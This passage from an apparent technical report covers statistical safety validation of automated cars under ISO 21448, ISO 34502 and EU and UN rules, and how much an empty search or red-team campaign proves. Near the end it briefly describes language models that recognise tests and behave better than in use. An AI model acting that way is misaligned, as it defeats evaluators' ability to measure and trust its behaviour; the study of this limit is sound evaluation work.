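- **Missing conditions.** The severity of a collision may depend on the behaviour that caused it, so P(S|C) should also be conditional on the hazardous behaviour and the situation.
- **Missing sum.** Several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, but the formula covers one.
- **Dependence on the system.** The example takes the probabilities as known from field data, although a car whose route planner prefers motorways will meet more lorries than the cars in the data did.

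They propose an upper bound instead. For each combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that could lead to the harm H, the developer multiplies four probabilities, and then adds up the results:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

In this version, when the search finds a new triggering condition, it adds a term to the sum, and the developer then has to estimate the term's size. The bound assumes that the harm arises only from combinations the developer has identified, so it can limit the risk from known hazardous scenarios but doesn't include the risk from unknown ones.

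### Dividing hazardous behaviour into trigger and response

Annex C.6.3.2 splits the hazardous behaviour itself. Its expected rate equals the rate at which the car meets a trigger, multiplied by the probability that the car then behaves hazardously:

E[HB] = E[trigger] × P(HB|trigger)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the car brakes without cause only when the sun is low behind a road sign. The acceptable rate is still one event per 100,000 km. The developer could proceed as follows:

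1. Use traffic data to show that the car meets such a sign at most once per 1,000 km, with an error probability *α*₁ of 2.5%.
2. Divide the acceptable rate by this figure. The car may brake for at most 1 in 100 of these signs.
3. Test the car on a random sample of such signs. If it passes 368 in a row, the failure probability is below 1%, with an error probability *α*₂ of 2.5%.
4. Combine the two results. The overall confidence is at least 1 − (*α*₁ + *α*₂), or 95%, since in the worst case the two error probabilities add up.

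The car would have to drive about 368,000 km to meet all 368 signs in ordinary traffic, more than the 300,000 km the developer wanted to avoid. The method saves effort only if the developer can stage the encounters or take them from recordings. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a study of false braking. They proposed using recordings from older systems, but developers would first have to show that the old and new data are equivalent.

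A search can make this calculation possible by finding that low sun behind a sign is a trigger, but it cannot show how often the trigger occurs. It also does not directly provide the failure probability, because the 368 signs would have to resemble a random draw from those that drivers meet, and an optimiser picks the most confusing ones. If the exposure distribution is known, importance sampling can correct for the optimiser's choices by weighting each run.

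### Carrying a target over to another condition

A failure probability measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the example in Annex C.6.3.2 assumes a single environment. They tested the effect of changing the environment, using lidar software that detects cars and rejects uncertain detections.

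They used recorded data from one condition to choose an uncertainty threshold that kept the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit. They then applied the same threshold in another condition, switching between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets with separately trained detectors. A statistical test then showed that the limit still held, that it did not, or that the data were inconclusive.

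Successive lidar frames from one drive show much the same scene, so they are not independent tests. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, they could settle only 5 of 240 outcomes. In all five, the rate of wrong detections was within the limit, but that limit was an exploratory 10%, too loose for a performance target. Confirming a 1% limit would have required at least 368 sequences without a wrong detection, by the same arithmetic as for the road signs. The larger dataset had 67 test sequences, and the weather comparison had only 9 to 12 test sequences in rain.

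Counting individual frames settled 168 outcomes, but without a guaranteed error rate. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen on near objects often failed on far ones, and thresholds chosen in clear weather often failed in rain. In one case, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the software separates right from wrong detections did not fall, so it would not have revealed the increase.

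Some thresholds did meet the 1% limit after the switch, but they kept at most 29% of the correct car detections. A developer who applies a target to a new condition should therefore report how many correct detections remain.

Patel and Jung did not show that rain causes hazardous behaviour, and their rainy and clear recordings also differed in location and traffic. Still, the study gives developers good reason to retest a target under each triggering condition that a search finds.

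### Redundant sensors

Annex C.6.3.3 covers systems with several independent channels, any one of which can do the job. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, apply similar reasoning in the safety process for BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. They use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove safety through field tests alone, which would take a large fleet many years. They also criticise ISO 21448 for suggesting that developers break a vehicle-level criterion down into component requirements but being vague about how.

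In their example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. With a uniform prior, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the developer would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

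The calculation fails if a single condition can blind two sensors. If heavy spray hid the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 1,000, the car would fail about 90 times as often as calculated. An optimiser is well suited to searching for such conditions because its score can measure how close two sensors come to missing the same pedestrian. Finding one realistic case would disprove independence. If the search finds none, the developer still needs a physical reason to expect independence, or a statistical model that allows for some dependence.

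### The methods in Clause 11

The calculations so far require an identified hazardous behaviour or trigger, but Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote its central requirement, to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The tests as a whole must also cover a representative range of the possible scenarios.

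One method in clause 11.3 is to search for unknown scenarios by varying their parameters systematically or at random. A developer can reasonably count search-based testing under this method, since an optimiser varies parameters systematically. But an optimiser's runs are not representative, so other tests have to meet the representativeness part of the requirement.

Birkemeyer and colleagues report that Table 11 of the 2022 edition suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. The corresponding table in the 2019 version, which Becker and colleagues reproduce, had 12. They fall into five groups according to where the test cases come from:

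| Source of the test cases | Methods in the 2019 version |
|---|---|
| Random generation | Randomised input tests; in-the-loop tests on randomised cases |
| Deliberately difficult conditions | Added sensor noise; corner cases and foreseeable misuse; worst-case analysis |
| Engineers' selection or past experience | Vehicle tests of selected scenarios; simulation of selected scenarios; tests derived from field experience |
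| Ordinary driving | Long-term vehicle tests; fleet tests |
| No new test cases | Evaluation of the architecture; comparison with existing systems |

None of the 12 explicitly uses an optimiser that learns from earlier runs. Like search, the randomised tests use cases generated by software, and the tests of difficult conditions are designed to find failures.

The developer has to decide how much weight to give each method. Clause 9.3 of the 2022 edition requires developers to apply appropriate effort to each method they choose and to justify it, and mentions the distribution of scenarios as one possible basis. Under the 2019 version, engineers only had to choose a test length and give reasons for it, which the experts Becker and colleagues interviewed generally considered a gap. Two developers could therefore run the same search and give it very different weight in their safety cases.

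Becker and colleagues also distinguish tests that look for new hazards from tests that demonstrate safety. If a demonstration drive keeps revealing new hazards, the developer either started it too early or has a flawed validation plan. A search run before the drive is the first kind of test. If the drive then reveals hazards within the space the optimiser searched, the search was also less thorough than it seemed.

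Two parts of Annex C are relevant to search-based testing, although the annex is informative and imposes no requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft circulated for voting, lists C.5 as guidance on scenario parameterisation and sampling, which every search depends on. C.6 covers ways to reduce validation testing, and in the published edition it contains the calculations for triggers and for redundant channels.

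### Ways to shorten field testing

The failure-free distance becomes impractical at higher levels of automation, where the car has to meet stricter criteria without a driver as backup. A draft of ISO 5083 nevertheless suggested that a level 3 system needs about as much test driving as a level 2 system. Betschinske and colleagues, in work that Continental funded, therefore reviewed ten approaches to reducing the distance:

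| Approach | How it would reduce driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the acceptance criterion | Allows for behaviour that causes no harm | The factors may depend on each other |
| Decomposing the hazardous behaviour | Estimates triggers and responses separately | Probabilities from an older system may not apply |
| Redundancy | Tests each channel separately | Channels may share a cause of failure |
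| Lower certainty | Accepts a larger *α* or a smaller safety factor | The developer may appear negligent |
| Sequential testing | Avoids a restart after each failure | Error guarantees need suitably strict hypotheses |
| Bayesian statistics | Uses knowledge from earlier systems | No standard method turns that knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Favours roads where failures are more likely | Nobody has quantified the reduction |
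| Extreme value analysis | Estimates collision rates from near misses | Results depend on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Virtual field tests | Adapts old recordings to a new car | No published method validates the adaptation |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with a set of scenarios | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

High-yield routes and extreme value analysis partly resemble search. A developer who sends test cars to difficult junctions is doing on the road what an optimiser does in a simulator, and would have to correct the resulting failure rate in the same way. Extreme value analysis uses near misses, as an optimiser does, but it fits a distribution to near misses from recorded driving. Near misses from an optimiser would distort the fit, because the optimiser is set up to produce them.

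Scenario-based testing is the category closest to search-based testing. Betschinske and colleagues rated each approach on four criteria and describe the ratings as subjective. Scenario-based testing scored neutral to positive on whether its effect can be quantified, and neutral on both threats to validity and readiness for use. Its score for working without knowledge of the system's internals ranged from negative for full simulation to positive for real cars on a test track.

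The most developed version they describe has four steps. The developer identifies the scenarios in the operational design domain, determines how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulates the car's response, and calculates the expected number of undesired events. A search could add scenarios at the first step. The second step requires traffic data. The third requires parameter values distributed as they are in traffic, so an optimiser's failure rate should not be used there without correction.

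Even with accepted coverage thresholds, no scenario description could include every real-world influence, and the car could still fail between the tested parameter values. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace field driving. They expect that developers will still need some field driving even if scenario-based testing matures, because checking coverage requires data from real traffic.

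## Coverage in scenario-based testing standards

Nobody can set a threshold for sufficient coverage without first deciding how to measure the share of the scenario space that tests have exercised. One measure divides each parameter's range into classes and treats every combination of classes as a cell:

coverage = cells with at least one test ÷ all cells in the space

Developers may report other figures about the same tests, which are easy to confuse with coverage:

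- **Number of tests.** Ten thousand runs in one cell give the same coverage as a single run there.
- **Number of failures found.** A run that passes adds as much coverage as a run that fails.
- **Representativeness.** This is how closely the mix of tests matches the mix of real traffic. Testing every cell once gives a daily event the same weight as one that happens once in ten years.

### How ISO 34502 builds a scenario space

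According to the public preview of ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the search for hazardous scenarios can start from the system or from the scenario space. The standard concentrates on the scenario space. Engineers specify the relevant scenarios, look for the risk factors that make some of them critical, and compile the critical scenarios into a catalogue for testing.

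Separate annexes cover critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. For an automated car on a motorway, another car cutting in would be a traffic factor, low sun a perception factor and a strong side wind a vehicle control factor.

This analysis considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. ISO assigns anything specific to one implementation, including the limits of a machine-learning classifier, to system-based analysis. As a result, manufacturers and regulators can reuse the same catalogue. But a developer could cover the whole catalogue without noticing that the car's classifier confuses certain road signs with vehicles in perfect light. A search that runs the actual software can find such a weakness if it varies the signs. Even within a shared catalogue, the parameter values that maximise the risk depend on details such as the number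 and position of the sensors, so each developer has to look for them separately.

The value of coverage as evidence depends on the test objective. ISO describes two typical forms. One is a limit on a rate, like the validation targets in ISO 21448. Evidence for this has to be representative, and high coverage doesn't make up for unrepresentative tests. The other is a comparison with a reference model, for example that the system prevents every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. This objective applies to every scenario in the space, however rare, so high coverage supports the claim that the system meets it. If a search finds one valid counterexample, the claim is false.

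### The Japanese framework

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's openly published *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) describes the same approach. It begins with objections to two alternatives.

The association has two main objections to long test drives. A drive cannot rule out hazards from factors that did not arise during it, and there is no legal or social consensus on how many kilometres are enough, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify itself after an accident. The first objection is only partly convincing, because a representative drive without failures still gives an upper bound on the total failure rate, although it does not identify the remaining causes.

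The second alternative is a database of scenarios taken from recorded traffic and accidents. The association argues that the database's completeness still depends on how much data has been collected. Shared databases may also contain only images and vehicle trajectories, which don't show why an automated car might misread its surroundings or lose stability.

The association's own method starts from physics. A car can meet an unlimited number of situations, but only a limited number of physical principles govern how it handles them:

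| Task | Relevant physics | Example of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How light, radio waves and infrared travel | An overexposed camera image |
| Judgement | How road users move relative to each other | Another car cutting in |
| Operation | Forces on the body and tyres | A side wind |

The association claims that this breakdown can cover every safety-relevant root cause. It then uses traffic and accident data to look for gaps, and an annex compares the scenarios with German, American and Japanese accident records.

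The claim is plausible for the movements of vehicles, since a neighbouring car can only be in so many places and move in so many directions. It is much weaker for perception. The physics of light explains why a camera cannot see a sign against the sun, but not why a neural network mistakes a clearly visible sign for a lorry. Physics also does not determine what range each parameter should cover. The association takes the maximum lateral speed of a car that cuts in, 1.8 m/s, from observed traffic, so this part of the space depends on data just as a scenario database does.

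### Foreseeable and preventable accidents

The framework also restricts which accidents count against a car. It adopts a principle from a 2019 United Nations document, under which automated vehicles must not cause injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The association assigns a different response to each combination:

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
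| Foreseeable | No accident is acceptable, and scenario-based tests apply | The car reduces the damage |
| Not foreseeable | Developers learn from the case for later systems | Insurance, health support and legal rules deal with the consequences |

A scenario can be foreseeable but still unknown to a particular developer. A developer may know that cars cut in and that rain weakens lidar, but never have tried a certain combination of the two. An optimiser that searches within the foreseeable ranges can find such scenarios, but not those that lie outside the ranges or depend on something missing from the road model. Full coverage would not include those either.

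To decide what is preventable, the association models a competent and careful human driver. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach the maximum braking force of 0.774 g. The 0.4 seconds comes from a driving simulator study with 20 ordinary drivers, who took about 0.8 seconds the first time a car cut in and 0.4 seconds the second time, when they were expecting it. The association uses the second figure because it treats noticing the cut-in as a separate step.

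The evaluation is based on traffic scenarios. The car must also avoid collisions in these scenarios when its perception is disturbed, so each added disturbance multiplies the number of combinations to cover.

### A cut-in on a grid and under search

Suppose a developer simulates another car cutting in. Three parameters vary, and the developer divides each range into ten classes:

- the closing speed, from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 5 km/h
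- the gap when the other car enters the lane, from 5 to 55 m in steps of 5 m
- the other car's lateral speed, from 0.3 to 1.8 m/s in steps of 0.15 m/s

This gives 1,000 cells. In some of them, no car could brake in time, so the developer needs a rule for which collisions count as failures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains one. If the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is above

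*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here, *v* is the closing speed and *β* the maximum deceleration, which is 6 m/s² if all passengers are seated and belted. The car has *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start braking and *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 m.

The choice of rule strongly affects which collisions count as failures. At 20 km/h, the European threshold is 0.71 seconds, but the same formula with the Japanese driver's braking values gives about 1.4 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two times are measured from slightly different moments. Still, a collision after a cut-in at one second would be a failure under the European rule, although the Japanese driver probably could not have prevented it.

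Now suppose that the car has two weaknesses the developer doesn't know about:

- It brakes too late for abrupt cut-ins, with a closing speed above 50 km/h, a lateral speed above 1.5 m/s and a gap of 30 to 45 m. This affects 12 cells.
- It loses track of cars that drift across slowly, with a closing speed of 20 to 30 km/h, a lateral speed below 0.45 m/s and a gap of 10 to 15 m. This affects 2 cells.

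The European rule requires the car to avoid every collision in these 14 cells. One developer tests the centre of each cell on a grid. Another uses an optimiser, which tries 100 random points and then uses the near misses to guide its search towards the abrupt cut-ins. Of its remaining 900 runs, 600 fall in the 12 failing cells and 300 in the 33 cells around them.

| | Grid | Search |
|---|---|---|
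| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 14 | About 600 |
| Weaknesses found | 2 | Probably 1 |
| Coverage of single classes | 100% | Almost certainly 100% |
| Coverage of pairs of classes | 100% | About 68% |
| Coverage of cells | 100% | At most 14.5% |

The search finds about 40 times as many failures, but nearly all of them come from one weakness, late braking. Its 100 random runs have an 82% chance of missing the slow drift. The many failures still help engineers repair the late braking, because they show much more precisely where it begins.

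The last three rows of the table show why a coverage figure means little unless the measure is stated. The random runs almost certainly include all ten classes of every parameter, so the second developer could truthfully report 100% coverage by the weakest measure. The same runs cover less than a sixth of the space when coverage is measured by cells.

If the car fails throughout a region at least 5 km/h wide, 5 m long and 0.15 m/s deep, the grid test will reveal it, because a region that large must contain a grid point. The search supports no such claim about the cells it never visited. The grid can still miss smaller regions. A region half that size in each dimension has only a one in eight chance of containing a grid point.

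Full coverage also becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. The Japanese framework lists 15 parameters for its traffic scenarios. With ten classes each, they would form 10¹⁵ cells, and a simulator that completed a million runs per second would take more than 30 years to test each cell once. Developers therefore have to use a weaker measure, such as coverage of pairs of classes, or show that some parameters hardly matter.

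Neither developer has measured a collision rate. If one in 1,000 real cut-ins is a dangerous slow drift and one in 100,000 is a dangerous abrupt cut-in, the slow-drift weakness behind two of the grid's failures would cause 100 times as many collisions as the abrupt cut-in weakness behind the search's 600. A developer with enough computing time can run the grid first and then the search, and report the grid's coverage separately from the search's failures.

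### What the annexes would support

Five informative annexes of ISO 34502 are relevant to searching a scenario space. The public preview lists them by title. Judging by the titles and the standard's overview of its process, a developer could use them to support the following claims:

| Annex | Possible claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| F: qualification of virtual test platforms | The simulator matches the real car in the conditions where engineers compared them | Whether it also matches in the unusual conditions an optimiser finds |
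| G: scenario database and parameter variation methods | The tests used these values, chosen by this method | Values the method did not choose |
| H: segmentation of the test space | The tests reached this share of the segments | Whether the car behaves the same way throughout a segment |
| K: constrained random testing | The tests looked for unknown critical scenarios across the permitted space | Anything that the constraints exclude |
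| L: sufficiency of traffic data | The parameter ranges include nearly everything in the kind of traffic recorded | Rarer values, and traffic in other places |

Constrained random testing draws values at random within limits that keep the scenarios possible and relevant. It covers less than a grid of the same size, since 1,000 random cut-ins would reach only about 63% of the 1,000 cells. But if the developer samples evenly from the whole space and none of the 1,000 runs fails, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that failures occupy less than 0.3% of the space, by the same reasoning as for the failure-free distance. This is a share of the scenario space, so it is not a failure rate in traffic.

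A similar calculation shows how much traffic data a parameter range needs. Suppose engineers record 1,000 cut-ins and use the fastest lateral speed among them as the upper limit. If the next cut-in comes from the same kind of traffic, it has a one in 1,001 chance of being faster. A fleet that experiences a million cut-ins should expect about 1,000 outside the range, and even complete coverage of the range would not test the car on them.

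For overall safety guidance, ISO 34502 refers developers to a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, which ISO/TS 5083:2025 has since replaced. Despite Japanese objections, a draft of ISO 5083 still called for substantial test driving.

### The European Union's approval rules

EU law makes coverage part of the approval process but doesn't set a required numerical level. Under Annex III of the 2022 regulation, authorities may assess a manufacturer's results by analysing coverage and setting minimum thresholds "for various metrics". The authority also chooses combinations of test parameters, and the selected cases must provide "sufficient test coverage" of scenarios, parameters and environmental influences. The manufacturer must show that the car remains under safe control in untested conditions within the operational design domain.

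The European Commission prescribes a minimum set of scenarios, including the cut-in. Manufacturers must generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations and document how they did so. They can use expert knowledge, recorded data or both. They should not limit the values for critical scenarios to those already in databases, so the rules allow a search beyond the recorded ranges if the manufacturer can justify the values as reasonably foreseeable.

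The manufacturer also has to show separately that, compared with manually driven vehicles, the system does not increase the overall risk or the risk in any safety-relevant scenario. For the overall risk, the regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Search results are more useful for the scenario comparison, because one scenario with many failures can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the overall average.

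Simulation can support approval but cannot be the only basis for it. The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and list the scenarios and parameter limits used to validate it. The assessment defines the "envelope" in which the authority accepts simulated results. An optimiser may leave this envelope quickly, because it often finds failures at unusual parameter values. The developer should either confine the optimiser to the envelope or confirm on a test track any failures found outside it. Simulations with random elements must also be exactly repeatable, so that engineers can reproduce failures the search finds.

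*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the provisions on coverage and simulation unchanged. It added an annex for automated valet parking, which includes a test with a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. Passing this test shows only that the car stops for the object in the tested positions, but the annex requires the car to avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path. The authority can ask for further tests.

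### The United Nations regulations

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules are in two texts because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries are expected to begin incorporating, in whole or in part, into their own law after the vote, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which was still a draft in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

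Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page that collects the forum's session reports. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom to use search-based testing, but they have to argue for its relevance themselves.

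The global regulation combines virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed amendment from June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

Experts were still discussing what the scenario space should include shortly before the vote. The draft of Regulation No. 185 already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision. If a later version adds new kinds of road user, the same tests will cover a smaller share of the scenario space.

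A separate guidance document is meant to explain what evidence satisfies the requirements and help authorities apply them consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the responsible working party sent a revised draft to the forum for discussion in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027.

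## What a search that finds nothing shows

Coverage figures describe where the tests went. If no test failed, the developer will also want to draw a conclusion about the system, usually by an argument like this:

1. The search looked for failures.
2. If the system were unsafe, the search would probably have found one.
3. The search found none.
4. Therefore, the system is probably safe.

The test records can confirm what the search looked for and that it found nothing. They cannot confirm what it would have found in an unsafe system. That claim needs five premises:

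- The searched space contains the dangerous cases.
- The failure detector recognises a failure when one occurs.
- The simulator or test setting is faithful to real use.
- The search is powerful enough to reach a failure within the space.
- The system behaves in the test as it does in use.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search-based testing problem by the system, the search domain, the fitness function that scores each test, and the oracle that determines whether it failed. These four elements describe the search completely, but they don't describe the simulator's fidelity or the system's behaviour outside the test.

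### Objections and replies

The simulated search tried 50,000 images of road signs and found none that triggers the car's brakes. If the road model contains no lorries carrying signs, the search could not have found a case where such a sign triggers the brakes, however long it ran. The developer can narrow the claim to signs on posts, but then traffic data and field monitoring have to show how often the car meets signs anywhere else.

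The detector may also be too narrow. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (2025) points out that falsification tools need the user to write a formal specification. If the specification mentions only hard braking, a run in which the car swerves away from a sign counts as a pass. Testers can check the detector separately from the search by giving it recorded runs with known outcomes and inspecting a random sample of the runs it passed.

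If the simulator draws signs without glare, it cannot produce a failure that depends on glare. *Simulator Ensembles* proposes testing with several simulators, which can expose an error in one of them but not an error they all share. A search that finds no failures still produces a list of near misses, and engineers can reproduce some of these on a test track. If the real car comes closer to failing than the simulated one did, the simulator makes the scenario look safer than it is.

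A search can also lack power because the optimiser stays in a harmless part of the space. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) argues that a widely used family of multi-objective optimisers covers the failing region of a search space poorly. A developer who repairs one cluster of failures and repeats the same search may therefore find nothing even though other failures remain. The best way to address this problem is to measure the search's power on a system with a known failure.

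For a car, assuming that behavior in testing matches behavior in use requires little more than assuming that the simulator is accurate. A language model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Testers can make the tests more like real use and compare the results with deployment records, but the model may still detect a difference.

### The weight of an empty search as a number

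*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much a search that finds nothing should change someone's mind. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, describes the mathematics as elementary.

A campaign is one search, from the first test until the budget runs out. Let *q₁* be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q₀* the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. *q₀* is usually above zero, because an acceptable system may still fail in very rare or mild cases, and the detector may raise false alarms.

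A campaign therefore comes back empty with probability 1 − *q₁* if the system is unsafe and 1 − *q₀* if it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is unsafe after the result are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. Each further independent campaign multiplies the odds by the same ratio again, so *n* empty campaigns give:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ

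A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all, and a ratio near 0 means that it is strong evidence of safety. Kaur's illustrative values, starting from even odds, give these results:

| | *q₁* = 0.9, *q₀* = 0.1 | *q₁* = 0.9, *q₀* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one empty campaign | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.67 |
| Chance that the system is unsafe after one | 10% | 40% |
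| After two | 1.2% | 31% |
| After five | 0.002% | 12% |

Both procedures find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems, so they look equally good if the developer reports only that figure. But the procedure in the right-hand column also finds a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, so an empty result is unusual for both kinds of system. Five empty results from it are slightly weaker evidence that a system is acceptable than one from the other procedure. For the same reason, a high attack success rate against unsafe language models does not by itself make an empty search convincing.

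In driving, a very strong optimiser may have a high *q₀*, because almost any car will collide with something if the other vehicles move badly enough. The developer can lower *q₀* by defining failure more narrowly, for example by counting only the collisions that the European cut-in rule requires a car to avoid.

The number of empty campaigns needed depends on the starting odds and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The developer should then release only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. From even odds, this takes three empty campaigns with the selective procedure and twelve with the other. If the system starts out nine times as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the first empty campaign with the selective procedure only brings the odds to even.

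A fixed list of test prompts usually provides much less evidence per test. Kaur considers using 520 prompts to test whether a model's rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 or half that. If no answer is harmful, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one campaign of the selective procedure that finds nothing.

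### What counts as one trial

With a fixed list, each prompt can count as one trial, as long as the prompts are not close variants of each other. In an adaptive search, each test depends on earlier results, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial. A developer who entered *n* = 100 for the selective procedure would get a likelihood ratio of about 10⁻⁹⁵ instead of 0.11.

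To run a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different random seed or operator and use nothing from the first campaign. Even then, both campaigns may miss the same failures. Suppose that half of all unsafe systems have a kind of failure that the procedure finds 70% of the time, and the other half have a kind that it never finds. On average, *q₁* is 35%. If the procedure never finds a failure in an acceptable system, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 0.65⁵, or 0.12, for five empty campaigns. The true ratio is 0.50, and further campaigns cannot lower it below 0.5 because they would all miss the second kind of failure. To lower it further, the developer has to change the method as well as the seed.

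A similar limit can arise when a language model recognises tests. If an unsafe model has a one in five chance of recognising the test setting and then behaving well throughout, the ratio cannot fall below 0.2, even if *q₀* is zero. More generally, Kaur points out that when all test results depend on one policy the model adopts under test, more kinds of test cannot provide more information than that policy allows.

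### Adaptive tests and the formula for random sampling

If a share *p* of the space leads to failure, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So if 1,000 random cut-ins produce no failure, the failing share is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The formula requires every test to have the same chance *p* of failing, regardless of the other results.

An optimiser breaks this requirement. In the cut-in example, it made 100 random runs and then 900 more in 45 of the 1,000 cells. Suppose engineers had already fixed the late braking, but the optimiser still focused on those cells because they produced near misses, and all 1,000 runs passed. The formula would again give a limit of 0.3%, although at least 85% of the cells were never tested. Only the 100 random runs support such a limit, and it is about 3%.

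Researchers have measured how large such errors can be in fuzzing, the testing of software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of species in a forest. If many species have turned up exactly once, the next sample will probably contain a new one. The standard estimator divides the number of program parts that only one test has reached by the number of tests. The result serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. Fuzzing researchers call this chance "residual risk", a term that has a broader meaning in ISO 21448.

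Many modern fuzzers are adaptive, meaning that they keep inputs that reached new code and mutate them further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators made for random testing substantially underestimate the risk when applied to these fuzzers. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer learns, so estimates based on earlier tests are too low. An engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign orders of magnitude too early.

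Estimators designed for adaptive campaigns have not solved the problem. Lee and Böhme compared three of them in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), running 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each of eight programs. They checked each estimate against how often new inputs reached new code. One estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by about 2,600. The other two, including their own, were typically too high by factors of about 70 and 33. An overestimate wastes testing time, but an underestimate could lead a developer to release a system too early.

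### Positive controls and planted faults

A developer can estimate *q₁* with a positive control, which is a system known to have the failure. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take an old version that has the failure, or plant a fault in the current one.
2. Run the complete campaign on it, with the same budget, detector and stopping rule as in the real test.
3. Repeat the campaign from a fresh start, many times.
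4. Use the share of campaigns that find the failure as the estimate of *q₁*.

The people searching should not know which fault they are looking for, or they will steer towards it. The developer also needs to plant several kinds of fault, since one planted fault shows only how well the search finds similar failures. Planting faults systematically is called mutation testing. The faulty cruise controls of Birkemeyer and colleagues are an example, and *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers mutation testing aimed at safety.

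Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires a reference system that the developer already knows to be acceptable. If no good estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit. This is cautious, because a higher *q₀* makes an empty search count for less. Assuming that *q₀* is zero gives the most that an empty search could count for.

### How often searches find known failures in driving

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares search tools on standard problems known to contain failures. One group of problems involves a line of cars following each other. On the first requirement in this group, every tool with a reported result found a failure in all 10 runs. On the fourth, the five tools with a reported result found a failure in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 of their 10 runs.

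The choice of tool therefore matters greatly. If *q₁* is 10%, an empty run lowers the chance of that failure from 50% to 47% at best. Even the tool that succeeded every time was run only ten times, so at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 74%. The likelihood ratio of an empty run could then be as high as 0.26, even with no false alarms.

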